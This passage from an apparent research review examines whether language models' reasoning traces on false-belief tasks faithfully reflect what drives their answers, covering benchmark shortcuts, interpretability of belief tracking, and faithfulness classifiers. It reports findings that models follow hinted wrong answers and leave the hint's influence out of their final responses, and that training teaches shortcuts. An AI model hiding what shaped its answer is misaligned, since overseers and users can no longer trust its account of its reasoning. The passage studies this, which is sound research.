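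The correlation could also arise without any such dependence, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model gets the chain right 90% of the time and, independently, the answer right 90% of the time. On the other half, both rates are 20%. Within each half, the answer has nothing to do with the chain, yet phi over all the questions is 0.49, so the model would count as faithful. Changing a belief stated in the chain and then letting the model answer would be a better test of whether it uses the chain.

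Nickel and colleagues also found that asking Mixtral to reason raised its accuracy even when the chain it wrote was wrong, which they call a placebo effect. In the other models, large gains came only with correct chains, though again this could partly be because the questions with correct chains were easier.

### Errors and shortcuts in newer models

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, on three sets of social-reasoning questions. They read traces that ended in wrong answers and found five recurring kinds of mistake, of which three bear on grounding:

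- Evidence-grounding error: the model relies on something the prompt does not support, such as choosing a red basket because it "sounds plausible".
- State-tracking error: the model gets the order of events wrong, or who saw them. In the example, it concludes that Owen believes an object is where the last move put it, although he had already left.
- Commonsense and causal error: the model applies a familiar script that does not fit. In the example, it treats a conversation as a negotiation and invents motives to match.

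In the state-tracking example, the last move probably caused the step, but the story does not support it. In the red-basket example, nothing appears to support or cause the step. Reading a trace is enough to find that a step lacks support, but it can only suggest what caused the step. Gong and colleagues don't report how often each error occurred.

They also found that models relied on the list of possible answers. On Hi-ToM, a set of stories about people who move objects and leave rooms, removing the answer options raised accuracy from 0.549 to 0.691 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.481 to 0.629 for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode. The stories were the same in both conditions, so the options must have influenced the reasoning in a way unrelated to the characters' beliefs. In some traces, the model went through the options looking for a justification for each.

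Part of the gain may come from trace length. Most models were limited to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM clustered in that range. Some of those errors may therefore come from traces that reached the limit before giving an answer. If traces are shorter without options, accuracy would rise even if the reasoning were no better.

Most Hi-ToM questions can also be answered with a simple shortcut. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, used a language model to look for such shortcuts in eight popular benchmarks and found them in four. In Hi-ToM, a question might ask where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks the tangerine is. The shortcut is to ignore Chloe and name the place where the tangerine was when Oliver left. This gives the right answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs.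 Gong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, scored 0.608 on questions with four nested beliefs, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.196. Because the shortcut works so well on these questions, the gap does not show which model is better at tracking beliefs.

Training on such data can teach the shortcut. Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about stories from ExploreToM, one of the benchmarks with shortcuts. Its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 94.3% on ExploreToM but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on Hi-ToM. In one trace from a model trained on shortcut data, the model works out where Jack thinks the beans are, then immediately concludes that Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks they are there, without considering what Emma or Nathan saw.

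Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* that small models trained with reinforcement learning nearly stopped writing out their reasoning. The training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 41% to 79% while making its responses 88% shorter. Training on the answers alone, with no reasoning, worked about as well. A model can evidently learn to answer these questions correctly without writing down anyone's beliefs.

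A larger model kept writing detailed traces, so Lu and colleagues gave its traces to GPT-4o-mini. Without them, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 30.5% of the questions with four nested beliefs. With them, it correctly answered 91.8%, or 77.3% when the team removed the conclusions from the traces. The traces therefore contained useful information about the story, but this experiment cannot establish whether the larger model used that information for its own answer.

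No published study appears to have applied removal, gradients or resampling to individual sentences of false-belief traces. In the closest work, Zhong and colleagues trained models on four datasets without known shortcuts and then inspected attention maps. They conclude that training teaches the model to ground its reasoning in "anchor cues", which include both keywords and state changes. But a model could attend to the word "leaves" either because it tracks state or because it follows keywords. They also found that models trained to reason this way were more robust when the stories were altered, which is stronger evidence because it comes from changing the input.

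### The lookback mechanism

Looking inside a model can show whether it has any way of tracking beliefs. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies Llama-3-70B-Instruct using very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to answer what one of them believes a container holds.

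The team found that the model works roughly as follows:

1. It marks each character, container and drink internally as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks of the character and the container that belong with it.
3. When the question names Carla and her container, the model uses their marks to find the matching drink, and retrieves that drink's mark ("second").
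4. It uses this mark to find the word "coffee" and gives it as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback, because attention at a later token goes back to information stored at an earlier one. To test this account, they ran the model on the original story and on a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. They then copied the internal vector at the last token before the answer from the second run into the original run, one layer at a time.

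Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector apparently carried the mark "first", and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story. If the vector had carried the word itself, the answer would have been "tea". Copying after layer 56 gave "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word. The results held across 80 pairs of stories.

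Some stories also stated whether one character could see the other's actions. If the character could not, the correct answer to a question about the other's container was "unknown". When the team replaced the vectors at the sentence about visibility with those from a story in which the character could see, the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. This worked in layers 10 to 23. After layer 31, replacing the vectors at the question and answer tokens worked instead. In the layers between, the team had to replace both sets of vectors, which fits a lookback that needs matching information at both ends.

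As an internal equivalent of changing "Sally leaves the room" to "Sally watches Anne", a researcher could copy the vectors at x2 from the second story into a run on the original and let the model write its trace. If s3 then named the box, the model's internal record of what Sally saw would have influenced the step. A keyword follower would still name the basket in s3. The researcher would have to copy the vectors before the model writes s2, because the word "away" in the trace would otherwise contradict them.

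So far, the evidence covers only direct answers that the model got right. In the main stories, nobody changes the contents of a container after filling it, so a character may lack a belief but never has an outdated one like Sally's. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in stories from another dataset, BigToM. This makes it less plausible that large models answer such questions with a pure keyword rule. But a model could still track beliefs internally and write a trace that does not depend on them.

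### Mentioning a cue is not depending on it

People often judge whether reasoning depends on some part of the prompt by checking whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows that such judgements are unreliable. Young analysed 10,276 traces from 12 open models answering multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favoured it, and each time the model had switched from its original answer to the hinted one.

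Three automatic classifiers judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer. The simplest searched for 38 word patterns and counted 74.4% of the traces as faithful. A pipeline that passed the remaining traces to a panel of three language models counted 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. The pipeline counted 97.3% of those traces as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 only 53.9%. In 883 traces the pipeline alone accepted the acknowledgement, and in 2 traces Claude Sonnet 4 alone did. The two agreed on 56.5% of the traces, but classifiers with these rates would agree on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore

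κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

The classifier also affected how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young attributes the disagreement to different standards, since word patterns detect any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 looked for signs that the conclusion relied on it.

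But all three classifiers use only the text of the trace. A trace can appear to set the hint aside ("The professor suggests B, but I should check for myself") even if the hint decided the answer, or appear to rely on it ("The professor suggests B, so B") even if the model would have chosen B anyway. The evidence that the hint mattered comes from rewriting the prompt and comparing the answers with and without the hint. A control would strengthen that evidence, because adding any sentence to a prompt can change an answer. Adding an irrelevant remark would show how often models switch to the hinted option for other reasons.

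Where one looks for a mention also matters. The companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), used a keyword search and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final responses. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that final responses are usually much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

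The same confusion occurs with false-belief stories. In one response in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the model calls its story "a classic example of how external information (the written label) can influence belief" and adds that this holds even when the label contradicts what the person has just done. But someone who has just filled a bag knows what is in it, regardless of the label. The response mentions what the person has just done, which should decide the matter, and then draws the conclusion that fits the standard story.

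In the marble story, a keyword search for x2 would accept "Sally left, so she thinks it is in the basket" as grounded in x2, and a stricter judge probably would too, since the sentence presents her absence as the reason. But if the model writes "Sally watched, so she thinks it is in the basket" when x2 is changed to say she watched, her absence was never the reason. A step can also depend on x2 without mentioning it. A trace that reads only "She will look in the basket" doesn't say that Sally left, but it depends on x2 if it becomes "She will look in the box" when she watches.
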